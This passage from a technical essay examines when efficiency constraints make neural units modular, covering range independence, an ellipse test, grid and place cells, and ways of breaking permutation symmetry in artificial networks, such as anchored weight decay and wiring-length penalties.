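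Their model uses the linear, nonnegative codes described earlier, and its readout must recover every variable exactly. The model minimizes the average squared activity plus $\lambda$ times the squared incoming and outgoing weights.

Suppose a unit has weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on two uncorrelated variables with mean zero. We can replace it with two pure units, one for each variable, with the same weights. The total variance stays the same, so only the baselines matter. If the mixed unit has baseline $b$ and the pure units have baselines $b_1$ and $b_2$, mixing saves energy when $b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$. This inequality cannot hold if both weighted variables can reach their minimum together, since then $b = b_1 + b_2$.

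For the general condition, let $\bar s$ be the variables with their means subtracted, and flip signs where necessary so that no variable's minimum is further from zero than its maximum. The best code is modular if and only if

$$\Big(\min_i w\cdot\bar s^{(i)}\Big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_jw_k\langle\bar s_j\bar s_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j w_j^2\Big(\min_i\bar s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

for every weight vector $w$ with more than one nonzero entry, where $i$ runs over the inputs. On the left are the mixed unit's baseline energy and the variance that correlations add to it (or remove, if the sum is negative). On the right is the baseline energy of the pure units that could replace it. If $w$ has only one nonzero entry, the "mixed" unit is already pure and the two sides can be equal, so the inequality has no force there.

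The penalty strength $\lambda$ doesn't appear in the inequality. For given encoding strengths, the readout weights are smallest when the layer encodes the variables along orthogonal directions, as a modular code does. Mixing therefore can't make the weights smaller, so whether units mix depends on the activity penalty. If the inequality fails for some $w$, we can shift a little activity from the pure units to a new mixed unit with those weights. This lowers the activity penalty, while the weight penalty, already at its minimum, doesn't change to first order. The argument requires at least one more unit than there are variables.

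### A square, a diamond and a disc

If two uncorrelated variables each run from −1 to 1, their joint range could be the whole square, a diamond with its corners on the axes ($|s_1| + |s_2| \leq 1$), or a disc of radius 1. Rotating a pair of units doesn't change their total variance, so we only need to compare baselines.

| Joint range | Baseline energy, aligned units | Baseline energy, units rotated by 45° | Cheapest code |
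|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | One variable per unit |
| Diamond | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Sum and difference |
| Disc | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Any rotation |

In the diamond, the two variables are never both at −1, so $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ never falls below −0.71 and a small baseline is enough. The diamond is also a square with the sum and difference of the variables as its axes. The sum and difference can therefore take every combination of their extreme values, so the theorem predicts separate units for each. These units mix $s_1$ and $s_2$, but an investigator who had started with the sum and difference as the variables would call them modular.

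The square is an example of range independence. Dorrell and colleagues prove that if each variable can take its lowest value at both extremes of every other variable, the best code is modular, however strongly the variables are correlated. The result also holds for variables with several dimensions, such as a position on a plane, and for activity penalties that use any power above 1. For an absolute-value penalty, the result guarantees only that no mixed code is better than the modular one.

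### The ellipse test

The condition has a geometric form. Let $F$ be the matrix with $(\min_i \bar s_j^{(i)})^2$ on its diagonal and $-\langle\bar s_j\bar s_k\rangle$ elsewhere. The inequality then reads

$$\Big(\min_i w\cdot\bar s^{(i)}\Big)^2 > w^TFw.$$

The points $y$ with $y^TF^{-1}y = 1$ form an ellipse, which extends a distance $\sqrt{w^TFw}$ from the centre in the direction of a unit vector $w$. The data must reach further than the ellipse in every mixed direction, which means their *convex hull*, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them, must enclose the ellipse. *Convex Efficient Coding* adds that the hull may touch the ellipse only where the ellipse extends furthest along an axis.

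For the three shapes above, $F$ is the identity and the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square encloses the circle and touches it at four points, all on the axes. The diamond lies inside the circle. The disc coincides with the circle, so they touch everywhere and any rotation is allowed.

The best code can be modular even when the range isn't a perfect square. Suppose we cut all four corners off the square equally, which keeps the variables uncorrelated. The best code stays modular until the cuts remove 29% of each side's length at each end. The shape is then a regular octagon whose eight sides all touch the circle. With deeper cuts, the best code mixes the variables. Correlation tilts the ellipse but keeps it inside the square. A positive correlation stretches the ellipse towards the corners where one variable is high and the other low, so these rarer combinations matter most for keeping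 the units modular.

The picture works only if $F$ is positive definite, which makes the ellipse a closed curve. Otherwise one has to check the inequalities directly, because the best code can still be modular. For example, suppose two variables each equal −1 three quarters of the time and 3 the rest of the time, have a covariance of 2.5, and occur in all four combinations. Then $F$ is not positive definite, but every inequality holds and the best code is modular. Dorrell and colleagues write that the code must mix whenever $F$ is not positive definite, which conflicts with their own result about range independence.

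Even a rare input counts towards the range. Suppose size and brightness are each −1 or 1, and the small, dim spot has probability 0.01 while the other three have 0.33 each. A unit with activity $s_1 + s_2 + 2$ has an average energy of 7.92. Reversing its weights lowers this to 2.80, but two pure units with weights of the same size together use 2.72. If the small, dim spot never occurs and the others are equally likely, the activity $s_1 + s_2$ is nonnegative without the added 2. Its average energy is 1.33, compared with 2.67 for the two pure units.

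The result depends on perfect reconstruction, and it seems implausible that one input in a hundred would determine how a brain's neurons are arranged. When Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on four such points, the units were modular if errors were heavily penalized. With a weaker penalty, the best network was less accurate but used less energy, and its units mixed variables.

### Corner cutting in trained networks

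Dorrell and colleagues also tested the theorem on linear autoencoders. Removing one point from a dataset left part of the ellipse outside the hull, and the units changed from modular to mixed. Across many datasets, they measured the angle between the weights of the most mixed unit and the nearest axis. The angle was zero when the inequalities held and tended to grow with the size of the violation. A measure of statistical dependence between the variables did not predict the angle.

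The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear layers, where rectified units can avoid the penalty for a baseline, so the evidence for them is experimental. One network received a 9 × 9 image with a single bright pixel. Its task was to report which of nine 3 × 3 blocks contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that block ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. It had 25 hidden ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights. When every combination was equally common, separate groups of units encoded "what" and "where", but without the constraints, the units mixed them.

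Removing combinations from one corner of the what–where grid caused strong mixing, but removing them along the diagonals did not. Showing some combinations more often than others correlates the two numbers but leaves their range intact. This caused less mixing than removing enough of a corner to make them equally dependent.

Removing a single corner point did not cause mixing, nor did removing one from each of the four corners. The linear theory suggests that these cuts were too small. With nine values per variable, losing a corner point removes one of the eight steps along a side, or 12.5%, well short of the 29% at which the octagon appears.

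The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder with three variables. It also appeared in an image autoencoder that instead encourages modular codes by rounding each hidden unit to one of ten values and using strong weight decay. These results match the theory's predictions about which changes to the data reduce modularity most, but they don't show that it predicts exactly where mixing begins.

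### Rhythms in recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at each time step. Dorrell and colleagues studied linear recurrent networks that must output two steady waves, $\cos(\omega_1t)$ and $\cos(\omega_2t)$. Time determines both waves, so they are never statistically independent, but they can still be range independent.

Suppose the second wave is exactly twice as fast as the first. Whenever $\cos t$ reaches its trough of −1, $\cos 2t$ is at its peak of 1. A unit with activity $\cos t + 0.2\cos 2t$ therefore needs a baseline of only 0.8, or 0.64 in energy. Separate units with the same weights need baselines of 1 and 0.2, or 1.04 in energy, so mixing uses less energy. The same is true for any whole-number ratio, because the faster wave has the same value at every trough of the slower one and can be arranged to raise those troughs.

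With a ratio of 3/2, the faster wave is in opposite phase at successive troughs of the slower one, so it alternately adds and subtracts the same amount there. With an irrational ratio, the two waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values. Dorrell and colleagues prove that units mix the waves if the ratio is a whole number but not if it is irrational, provided the task lasts forever and the penalty on recurrent weights is large enough to exclude other frequencies. For the remaining fractions, their proof covers only waves with no phase difference. In simulations, networks with these ratios were also modular. In a task of finite length, a ratio close enough to a whole number has the same effect as a whole number.

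Recurrent ReLU networks that had to combine two input rhythms nonlinearly showed the same division between harmonic and other frequencies. In another experiment, ReLU networks learned to imitate smaller tanh networks whose activity the experimenters could control. Modularity survived when the smaller networks' units were correlated, as long as their activity still reached every corner of its joint range. Removing those corners destroyed modularity, and making them rarer destroyed it more slowly.

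### Grid cells, objects and rewards

The entorhinal cortex, which exchanges signals with the hippocampus, contains some of the neurons that are easiest to interpret. A *grid cell* fires at many places in a room, which form a hexagonal lattice. An *object-vector cell* fires when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object.

Whittington and colleagues explain this division by the structure of the animal's task. An animal that has to find objects must track its position in the room and its position relative to the objects. If the objects move from one context to the next, these two positions are independent. In this case, networks trained with the biological constraints developed a separate population of units for each position, one resembling grid cells and the other object-vector cells. If the objects never move, position in the room determines position relative to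 the objects, and the theory no longer predicts separate populations.

Grid cells can depend on reward as well as position. In *The Entorhinal Cognitive Map is Attracted to Goals* (Boccara, Nardin and colleagues, 2019), rats learned three new hidden reward locations every day on a cheeseboard maze. In 89% of the grid cells, at least one firing field (a place where the cell fires) moved significantly closer to a reward. The effect was strongest for fields near a reward and faded at about 30 cm. The lattices of fields were less regular than in an open arena without rewards, and applying the measured movements to recordings from the arena produced a similar loss of regularity. Differences in the rats' routes, speed or heading didn't account for the changes.

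Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo (2019), in *Remembered Reward Locations Restructure Entorhinal Spatial Maps*, compared free foraging with a task in which rats had to remember a reward location. According to Dorrell and colleagues, the grids rotated between the two tasks but still encoded only space.

Range independence might explain the difference between the experiments. Butler and colleagues alternated the memory task with foraging for randomly placed food, so a rat could encounter every combination of position and reward. In the experiment by Boccara and colleagues, the rewards stayed in the same places all day and some combinations never occurred. Statistical independence can't explain the difference, because reward and position were correlated in both experiments.

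Dorrell and colleagues tested this account in a linear recurrent network that moved through rooms of nine locations and had to output its position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was placed at random, and in the others it was at one of two fixed locations. The units stayed modular as the share of rooms with fixed reward locations rose, and mixed position and displacement only when every room was of this kind.

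This explanation of two existing results is neat, but it relies on some generous readings of them. Butler and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that the maps "restructured to incorporate a learned reward location", which improved the decoding of position near the reward. Simons Foundation's *Grid Cells Encode Both Meaning and Position* (2019) notes that a grid's orientation usually stays the same across environments but here shifted between foraging and the rewarded task. A cell whose grid rotates when the task changes depends on the task as well as on position, so it is purely spatial only within one task.

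The theory also doesn't specify the period over which a brain would determine the range. Boccara and colleagues moved the rewards every day, so far more combinations of position and reward occurred over many days than within one. The theory predicts warped grids only if the neurons adapt to something like a single day's combinations. They may do so, since entorhinal fields were still gathered around the previous day's rewards the next morning. A more direct test would vary only how often the rewards move.

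### A pure unit that looks mixed

Correlated variables can also mislead an investigator who fails to measure one of them. Suppose a network tracks the size, brightness and closeness of a spot, and one unit encodes only closeness. Near spots tend to be larger and brighter, so closeness has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other. If all three have variance 1 and the investigator records only size and brightness, the best linear fit to the unit's activity is

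$$0.6 \times \text{size} + 0.6 \times \text{brightness}.$$

The fit explains 72% of the variance, and the unit looks like an even mixture of two variables that it doesn't encode.

Dorrell and colleagues demonstrated this in a linear recurrent network that tracked three objects. The objects were placed randomly in some rooms and along a diagonal line in others, so their positions were correlated but range independent. Each unit encoded one object. When the analysis left out the third object, the units that encoded it appeared to respond to the first two.

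To test whether a unit mixes variables, one can measure how much its activity reveals about one variable once all the others are known. Dorrell and colleagues used this conditional measure in their experiments because, under an ordinary measure, a pure unit would appear to carry information about every variable correlated with its own. But the conditional measure only accounts for variables the investigator has thought of, so a neuron that encodes a single overlooked variable can still look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that this may explain some reports of mixed neurons in the entorhinal cortex, but they accept that others are genuine, such as cells that combine position and velocity to update the animal's estimate of where it is.

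### Why the problem is convex in the similarity matrix

A problem is convex if the average of any two permitted solutions is also permitted and has a loss no higher than the average of their losses. Every local optimum is then also a global one. Choosing the activity of individual units is not a convex problem. Suppose one network has a size unit followed by a brightness unit, and another has them in the opposite order. Averaging their activities gives two identical units, from which no readout can recover both variables.

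*Convex Efficient Coding* avoids this by treating the similarity matrix as the thing to optimise. The two networks with swapped units have the same matrix, so averaging causes no trouble. In general, let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ hold the activity of two populations, with one column per input. Scaling each by $\sqrt{1/2}$ and placing them side by side in one large layer gives the similarity matrix

$$\tfrac12Z_1^TZ_1 + \tfrac12Z_2^TZ_2,$$

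which is exactly the average of the two original matrices. If neither population has negative activity, nor does the combined one. The same construction works for ReLU units.

Average squared activity is the sum of the matrix's diagonal divided by the number of inputs, so it is linear in the matrix. The squared weights of the smallest possible readout are a convex function of the matrix. Many combinations of these costs and constraints therefore give convex problems when the layer has at least as many units as inputs. If the best solution needs only a few units, it is also the best solution for a smaller layer with at least that many units.

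Because the problem is convex, one can prove that a modular code is globally optimal by checking only small changes to it. The optimum can still be hard to compute, since even deciding whether a given matrix could come from nonnegative activity is NP-hard.

### Recovering variables from a mixture

A network often receives mixtures of the variables. *Convex Efficient Coding* considers inputs $x = As$, where the columns of $A$ show how each variable appears in the data and need not be at right angles. Its theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the best linear, nonnegative autoencoder to recover the variables, with each unit depending on at most one variable and each variable having at least one unit.

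The test is the ellipse test with a new matrix. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the variables,

$$F = \lambda D(A^TA)D - \lambda(A^TA)^{-1} - \Sigma,$$

where $D$ is diagonal with entries

$$D_{jj} = \sqrt{\frac{\langle\bar s_j^2\rangle + (\min_i\bar s_j^{(i)})^2 + \lambda\big((A^TA)^{-1}\big)_{jj}}{\lambda(A^TA)_{jj}}}.$$

Suppose we add a faint new unit with weights $w$ to the best modular code. The first term of $F$ gives the reduction in the energy of the readout weights, and the other two give the energy that the unit's incoming weights and variance add. So $w^TFw$ is the net reduction, and the unit is worth adding if this exceeds the energy of its baseline. When the columns of $A$ are orthonormal, $F$ is the earlier matrix.

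Overlapping columns can cause mixing even when the variables are independent. Let two variables be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the columns of $A$ have length 1 and dot product $r$. The off-diagonal entry of $F$ is then

$$r\left(\frac43 + \frac{2\lambda}{1-r^2}\right),$$

and the best code is modular only while this entry stays between −1 and 1. With a very small $\lambda$, the limit is $r = 0.75$. With $\lambda = 1$, it is about 0.28. Reducing the weight penalty therefore helps but doesn't guarantee modular units, as Whittington and colleagues had argued it should. The gain from mixing can be slight, however. With $r = 0.9$ and a very small $\lambda$, the best code lowers the cost by only about 1%, by adding a unit for the sum of the variables.

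Overlap can also have the opposite effect. A positive $r$ stretches the ellipse towards the corners where both variables are high or both are low. If the data lack the other two corners, this stretching can bring the whole ellipse inside the hull, making modular units optimal where they otherwise would not be.

### When only reordering is possible

An investigator usually doesn't know the true variables, so *Convex Efficient Coding* also considers uniqueness without referring to them. It starts with a population whose activity is nonnegative and considers which other nonnegative populations of the same size have the same similarity matrix. These are the rotations and reflections of the original that keep all activity nonnegative.

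Two units have unique tuning curves, apart from their order, only if each is sometimes silent while the other is active. In the original size-and-brightness example, the three spots of light gave the activity patterns (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). These are far enough from the axes that a rotation of up to 18 degrees in either direction keeps them nonnegative and changes both tuning curves. If other spots also gave the patterns (3, 0) and (0, 3), any small rotation would make one unit's activity negative.

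For larger populations, the theorem again uses an ellipse (or ellipsoid, in more dimensions), centred on the vector $m$ of the units' mean activities. Its matrix $F$ can be any positive definite matrix whose diagonal entries are the squared means. If the convex hull of the activity patterns encloses at least one such ellipse and touches it only in the permitted places, then reorderings of the units are the only rotations or reflections that keep the activity nonnegative.

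To prove this, let $o_n$ be the rows of the rotation, one for each new unit. A new unit that is never negative on the hull is also never negative on the ellipse inside it, which requires $(o_n\cdot m)^2 \geq o_n^TFo_n$. Summed over all units, the left side is $\|m\|^2$ because rotation preserves length, and the right side is the sum of the diagonal of $F$, which is also $\|m\|^2$. The inequality must therefore be an equality for every unit, so each row lies on the boundary, where the condition on touching allows only the original axes.

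*Convex Efficient Coding* applies this to place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire in one part of an environment. Two cells with well-separated fields pass the test, but two whose fields overlap heavily fail it, and a rotation then gives them different tuning curves with the same similarity matrix. For example, a rotation can turn the patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2) into (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34). So the same nonnegativity constraint may uniquely determine the tuning of some neurons in a population but not of others.

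Grid cells come in groups called *modules*. The cells of one module share a lattice and differ only in how it is shifted, while different modules have lattices with different spacings. A population could carry the same information with cells that combine two lattices, so it isn't obvious why each module should have its own neurons. *Convex Efficient Coding* tested pairs of idealised grid cells from different modules. The pairs passed unless the frequency of one lattice was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. In those cases, a numerical search found a rotation that mixed the cells without making any activity negative. This matches the division between harmonic and other rhythms in the recurrent networks. The result explains why modules with unrelated spacings stay separate, but the claim that the spacings should be unrelated comes from other theories about how to encode position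 efficiently.

The theorem may still hold for groups of units when it fails for individual units. Under somewhat different assumptions, *Convex Efficient Coding* proves that the best code never mixes two range-independent groups of units, even if the units within a group can rotate among themselves. An investigator could then trust that a cell belongs to a particular group without giving much weight to its exact tuning curve.

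### A unique code for each matrix, but more than one best matrix

The theorem about tuning curves applies to a given similarity matrix. To conclude that every optimal network has the same units, one must also show that only one matrix is optimal. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee this, because a convex cost can reach its minimum at more than one matrix.

The tie between aligned and mixed ReLU units is an example. In both codes, each of the four units is sometimes the only one active. A rotation or reflection that keeps these patterns nonnegative can have no negative entries, so it can only reorder the units. Each code's tuning curves are therefore unique given its similarity matrix, but the two matrices differ and both are optimal. Because the problem is convex, their average is also optimal. A layer of eight units has this average matrix if it combines the four aligned and four mixed units,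 each with 0.71 times its original activity. An optimal layer can therefore contain both units that respond to one variable and units that mix two.

For linear codes, the readout cost is *strictly* convex, so it has no flat directions. *Convex Efficient Coding* uses this to show that the similarity matrix is unique once each unit's mean activity is subtracted. The remaining rotations are ruled out only if they raise the cost of the baselines, which any rotation does for the square but none does for the disc.

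### What older impossibility results still rule out

*Independent component analysis* is a standard method for separating mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. It looks for linear combinations of the recordings that are statistically independent. It fails if more than one of the signals has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The joint density of two independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1 is proportional to

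$$e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotated versions of the variables are therefore independent Gaussians too, and nothing in the data distinguishes the originals.

Nonnegativity does little to align units with the original variables when those variables are Gaussian. Gaussian variables have no lowest value, so no finite baseline can keep a linear unit nonnegative for every possible input. In a large finite sample, the convex hull is roughly circular, like the disc, and a few outliers determine whether the units align with the original variables.

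Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that with nonlinear codes, the difficulty extends to every continuous distribution. We can see why by stretching each variable separately until it is Gaussian, rotating the result, and then undoing the stretching. The new variables have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones, but each new variable depends on all the old ones. Unsupervised methods therefore need the further assumptions mentioned earlier.

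Range independence doesn't prevent this scrambling, because if the original variables fill a square, so do the scrambled ones. Units that encode the scrambled variables also have the same baselines and average energy as units that encode the originals, so limits on activity affect both codes equally. The theorems on modular units exclude the scrambled code because a linear readout can't recover the original variables from it. A network with a deep, nonlinear decoder could use either code, unless the scrambled one needed larger weights or was harder to learn.

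## What decides which unit does which job?

Constraints that determine a population's tuning curves may not determine which unit has which curve. For example, swapping the size unit and the brightness unit violates neither nonnegativity nor an energy budget, because both constraints treat every unit alike.

Unequal penalties would determine which unit represents which feature. Suppose size has a mean square of 4 and brightness a mean square of 1, and squared activity is penalized twice as heavily in unit 2 as in unit 1. If unit 1 represents size and unit 2 represents brightness, the total penalty is 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. Swapping them raises it to 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so minimizing the penalty assigns size to unit 1. In the linear autoencoder, unequal penalties likewise assigned each principal direction to a particular unit. With equal penalties, the assignment depends on the network's random initial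 weights.

### Random starting weights

As noted earlier, gradient steps cannot separate two identical units. To see why, take a network with one hidden layer and a single output, and let $\delta(x)$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to that output for input $x$. The gradients for unit $i$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = \sum_x \delta(x)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sum_x \delta(x)\,a_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,x.$$

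Apart from $\delta(x)$, which all the units share, these expressions contain only unit $i$'s own weights and bias, and the bias gradient has the same form. Two units that start with the same weights and bias therefore receive the same update at every step and stay identical throughout training. Random batches don't separate them, because both units are trained on the same batch.

*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* proves that a network starting in such a state behaves like a smaller network throughout training. In its experiment, a ReLU network was trained to classify MNIST digits, starting with a fraction of its hidden units identical. The network stayed in this state under both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant.

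Random starting weights let units learn different jobs. But every unit's weights are drawn from the same distribution, so every ordering of the units in the trained network is equally likely. Unit 17 in one training run is no more likely to match unit 17 in the next run than to match unit 18. Repeating a run with the same random numbers would reproduce the order, but the order would still carry no information about the task.

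### Dale's law and cell types

Chance has less to decide in a brain, because of the physical differences between neurons that Whittington and Dorrell list.

According to Dale's law, a neuron either excites other neurons by releasing glutamate or inhibits them by releasing GABA, but not both. In a model that follows this law, all of a unit's outgoing weights must have the same sign. If eight of ten units are excitatory and two are inhibitory, only units of the same kind can be swapped, which leaves 8! × 2! = 80,640 of the 10! = 3,628,800 orderings.

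Dale's law can also restrict mixing, at least when the units drive the outputs directly. In the rotated spot network, unit 1 has an outgoing weight of 0.71 to the size output and −0.71 to the brightness output, which the law forbids. The law would also break the tie between aligned and mixed ReLU units in favour of the aligned ones, because two of the four mixed units have to excite one output and inhibit the other, while each aligned ON unit only excites and each aligned OFF unit only inhibits. However, a brain can reverse a signal's sign by relaying it through an inhibitory neuron. The law also favours alignment with whatever the outputs are, so if the network had to output the sum and the difference of the two variables, the law would favour units for those instead.

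Genetic types add finer divisions. In the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions, neurons with D1 dopamine receptors belong to a "go" pathway that promotes actions, and those with D2 receptors belong to a "no-go" pathway that suppresses them. The dopamine neurons that send signals to the striatum are another type. Their activity resembles the error signal in temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that corrects its predictions of reward as new information arrives.

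A neuron's cell type narrows down its possible jobs, but many cells of the same type remain interchangeable. Whittington and Dorrell suggest that nonnegativity and pressure to use less energy might produce some of these functional groups even without genetic instructions, and that specifying the groups genetically may help the embryo build essential circuits reliably. They also note that several successful models of single neurons leave out Dale's law, so its effect on tuning may often be small.

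### The price of a long connection

A long axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) takes up space and uses energy. Suppose the spot network has its input and output for size on the left and those for brightness on the right. Neighbouring columns and layers are a distance of 1 apart, measured along the grid. With size in the left hidden unit and brightness in the right, the four connections each have length 1, for a total of 4. Swapping the hidden units makes every connection cross to the other column, which doubles the total to 8 without changing the output. A mirror image of the entire network, with its inputs and outputs also swapped, would again have a total length of 4. Minimising wiring length therefore fixes the order of the hidden units only if something else fixes the positions of the inputs or outputs.

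Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, built this cost into training. They conjecture that artificial networks are less modular than brains because the usual losses and penalties ignore the order of the units. Their method gives every unit a position and adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{\text{connections}} \text{length}\times|\text{weight}|,$$

along with a similar penalty on biases. Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections still in place, so the program also periodically tries swapping the most strongly connected units with others in the same layer. It keeps a swap if this shortens the wiring.

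One network that had to compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$ from four inputs split into two separate parts, one for each formula. In another, which had to output $x_1^2$, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$, one hidden layer ended up with just three active units, one per square. The drop in accuracy varied by task. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. The loss rose about eightfold for the sums of squares and elevenfold for a third formula, but it was still small.

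These results depend on the penalty on absolute weights as well as on location, because the penalty also removes connections and constrains rotation. On one regression problem, Liu and colleagues found that the absolute penalty alone gave a sparse network that wasn't modular. Adding either the length cost or the swaps made the network reasonably easy to read, and adding both worked best, as judged by eye.

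Visible modules can also be misleading. A network that learned addition modulo 59 (addition that wraps around to 0 after 58) developed three groups of units. Removing any one group cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so each apparently supplied something that the other two could not replace. Liu and colleagues compare the groups to voters, but accuracy should have fallen less if the voters were redundant.

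In related work, Jascha Achterberg and colleagues introduced recurrent networks with a spatial layout and a penalty on long-distance connections in 2023. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024), both spiking networks and networks with continuous firing rates developed a highly ordered modular structure. Their connections were easy to interpret given the known constraints, but individual units in a network with orderly wiring can still mix variables.

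The layout of a brain seems to matter too. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* trained recurrent networks on a cognitive task and compared their activity with brain scans. Only spatially embedded networks predicted the scans, and they did so only when the brain regions were in their true positions, not when the layout just made nearby units similar.

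### Maps in models of the visual cortex

In the primary visual cortex, or V1, neighbouring neurons usually respond most to edges of similar orientation. This orientation changes smoothly across the surface except at *pinwheels*, points around which all the orientations are arranged like the spokes of a wheel. Further along the visual pathway, the ventral temporal cortex contains patches of neurons that respond most to faces, places or other categories.

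In *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) reproduced both kinds of map with one network. They assigned the units in each convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, to positions on a simulated sheet of cortex, placing units that respond to nearby parts of the image near each other. They then trained the network on unlabelled photographs, with an added *spatial loss* that was lower when nearby units had more strongly correlated responses than distant ones. The table compares macaque recordings with the layer that best matched V1.

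| | Smoothness of orientation map | Pinwheel density | Units with sharp orientation tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without spatial loss | 0.28–0.39 | 0.2–0.8 | 35–50% |
| Network with spatial loss | 0.64–0.83 | 2.0–2.3 | 20–31% |
| Macaque V1 | 0.68 | About 3.1 | 45% |

The spatial loss made the map much more realistic but left too few sharply tuned units. It also reduced object recognition accuracy from 48.5% to 43.9%. In a later layer, the number and size of the category patches matched those in human ventral temporal cortex, although the layer also had patches for objects in general, which the human data lacked. Margalit and colleagues chose the strength of the spatial loss by comparing models with brain data, so some of the agreement reflects this choice. Still, a narrow range of strengths worked well for several measurements in both areas.

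The spatial loss changed the units' responses as well as their arrangement. Margalit and colleagues measured *effective dimensionality*, roughly the number of independent patterns in a layer's activity. In the later layer it was 27.8 without the spatial loss and 13.2 with it, compared with 16.7 in the human data. Reordering the units alone would not have changed this number. The task also mattered. When the network learned from category labels instead, the same spatial loss produced no category patches.

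These results support the wiring-length explanation only indirectly, because the network was not trained to shorten its connections. Margalit and colleagues estimated after training how much fibre would be needed to link active units in successive layers, and found that networks trained with a stronger spatial loss needed less.

Many properties of such maps can appear even if location plays no part in learning the responses. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) laid out the features of a deep network smoothly on a surface. The resulting map separated animate from inanimate things and large objects from small ones, and it contained regions selective for faces and scenes. A face region may therefore be part of a continuous map of objects rather than a separately specified module. However, when Margalit and colleagues tried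 a similar approach with another network, the category patches were too large.

### Networks without interchangeable units

Engineers can also make artificial units differ by design. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, tried two methods. One freezes some of each unit's incoming weights at random values, with a different set of frozen connections for each unit. The other replaces the elementwise activation function with

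$$\sigma(z) = \text{sigmoid}(Fz)\odot z,$$

where $F$ is a fixed random matrix and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each unit's activity then depends on the summed inputs of the other units in a fixed way, so units cannot simply trade places.

Lim and colleagues averaged the weights of separately trained networks to test whether their units had ended up in the same order. Averaging usually ruins ordinary networks because it blends units with different jobs. For a wide image classifier, the average of two ordinary networks had a test loss 2.64 higher than the networks themselves. Reordering one network to match the other before averaging reduced this gap to 0.51. With frozen weights, the gap was only 0.03 without reordering. The special activation function helped much less, leaving a gap of 1.49.

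Freezing weights also changed training. Lim and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line from each network's starting weights to its final weights. It fell steadily in all 300 networks with frozen weights, but in only 26% of ordinary ones. Frozen weights also helped *Bayesian* networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting. Permutation symmetry gives the ideal distribution many equivalent peaks, which a standard approximation with a single peak fits poorly. A 16-layer Bayesian network reached 55% accuracy on a ten-category image task with frozen weights and 14% without. However, networks with frozen weights sometimes took longer to train.

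*Remove Symmetries* proposes a method called *syre*, which changes weight decay so that it pulls each weight towards its own random value, or anchor, instead of towards zero. Suppose two units have incoming weights of 3 and 1. Ordinary weight decay charges 9 + 1 = 10 in either order. With anchors at 2 and 0, the original order costs 1 + 1 = 2 and the swapped order costs 1 + 9 = 10. In general, if the units have incoming weights $u_1$ and $u_2$ and anchors $p_1$ and $p_2$, swapping the incoming weights changes the cost by

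$$2(u_1-u_2)\cdot(p_1-p_2).$$

In the MNIST experiment, syre freed the network from its identical starting units, and the starting state no longer affected the final result.

Removing the exact symmetry isn't always enough to give units stable jobs. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) froze weights at zero instead of at large random values. Each unit still had a different set of missing connections, which formally rules out permutation symmetry, but averaging two networks worked badly again because real inputs are redundant. A unit with no connection to one pixel can often get the same information from neighbouring pixels, so many units can do the same job about equally well.

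For the same reason, anchors separate units only if they differ along directions in which the inputs vary. If the inputs vary in only a few directions, many units have nearly equivalent anchors. Bürgin and colleagues tested this with 64 hidden units, large frozen weights and artificial data. Averaging two networks lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points when the data varied in 2 dimensions, but by only 6 points when it varied in 32.

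Stronger anchoring can also make a network less expressive. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the frozen weights dominate, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units stays close to a network with random features and cannot approximate certain functions well. Its units do the same jobs in every run largely because the random weights the designer froze determine those jobs.

Two networks can average poorly for reasons other than having the same units in a different order. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) notes that, outside computer vision, good solutions are not always connected by a straight line, and cites evidence that networks without such a connection rely on different attributes of the input.

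### What a location tells an investigator

A stable location or cell type makes a unit easier to find again. An investigator can record from the same area or cell type in another animal and check whether the response recurs. In a smooth map, a neuron's neighbours give further evidence, since a neuron surrounded by cells that prefer vertical edges probably prefers nearly vertical edges too.

But a unit's location does not give it a meaning. Anchors could equally well keep the mixed units of the rotated spot network in the same positions in every training run. Cell types have the same limitation. A genetic marker can identify dopamine neurons, but researchers had to record the neurons' activity to connect them with errors in predicting reward.

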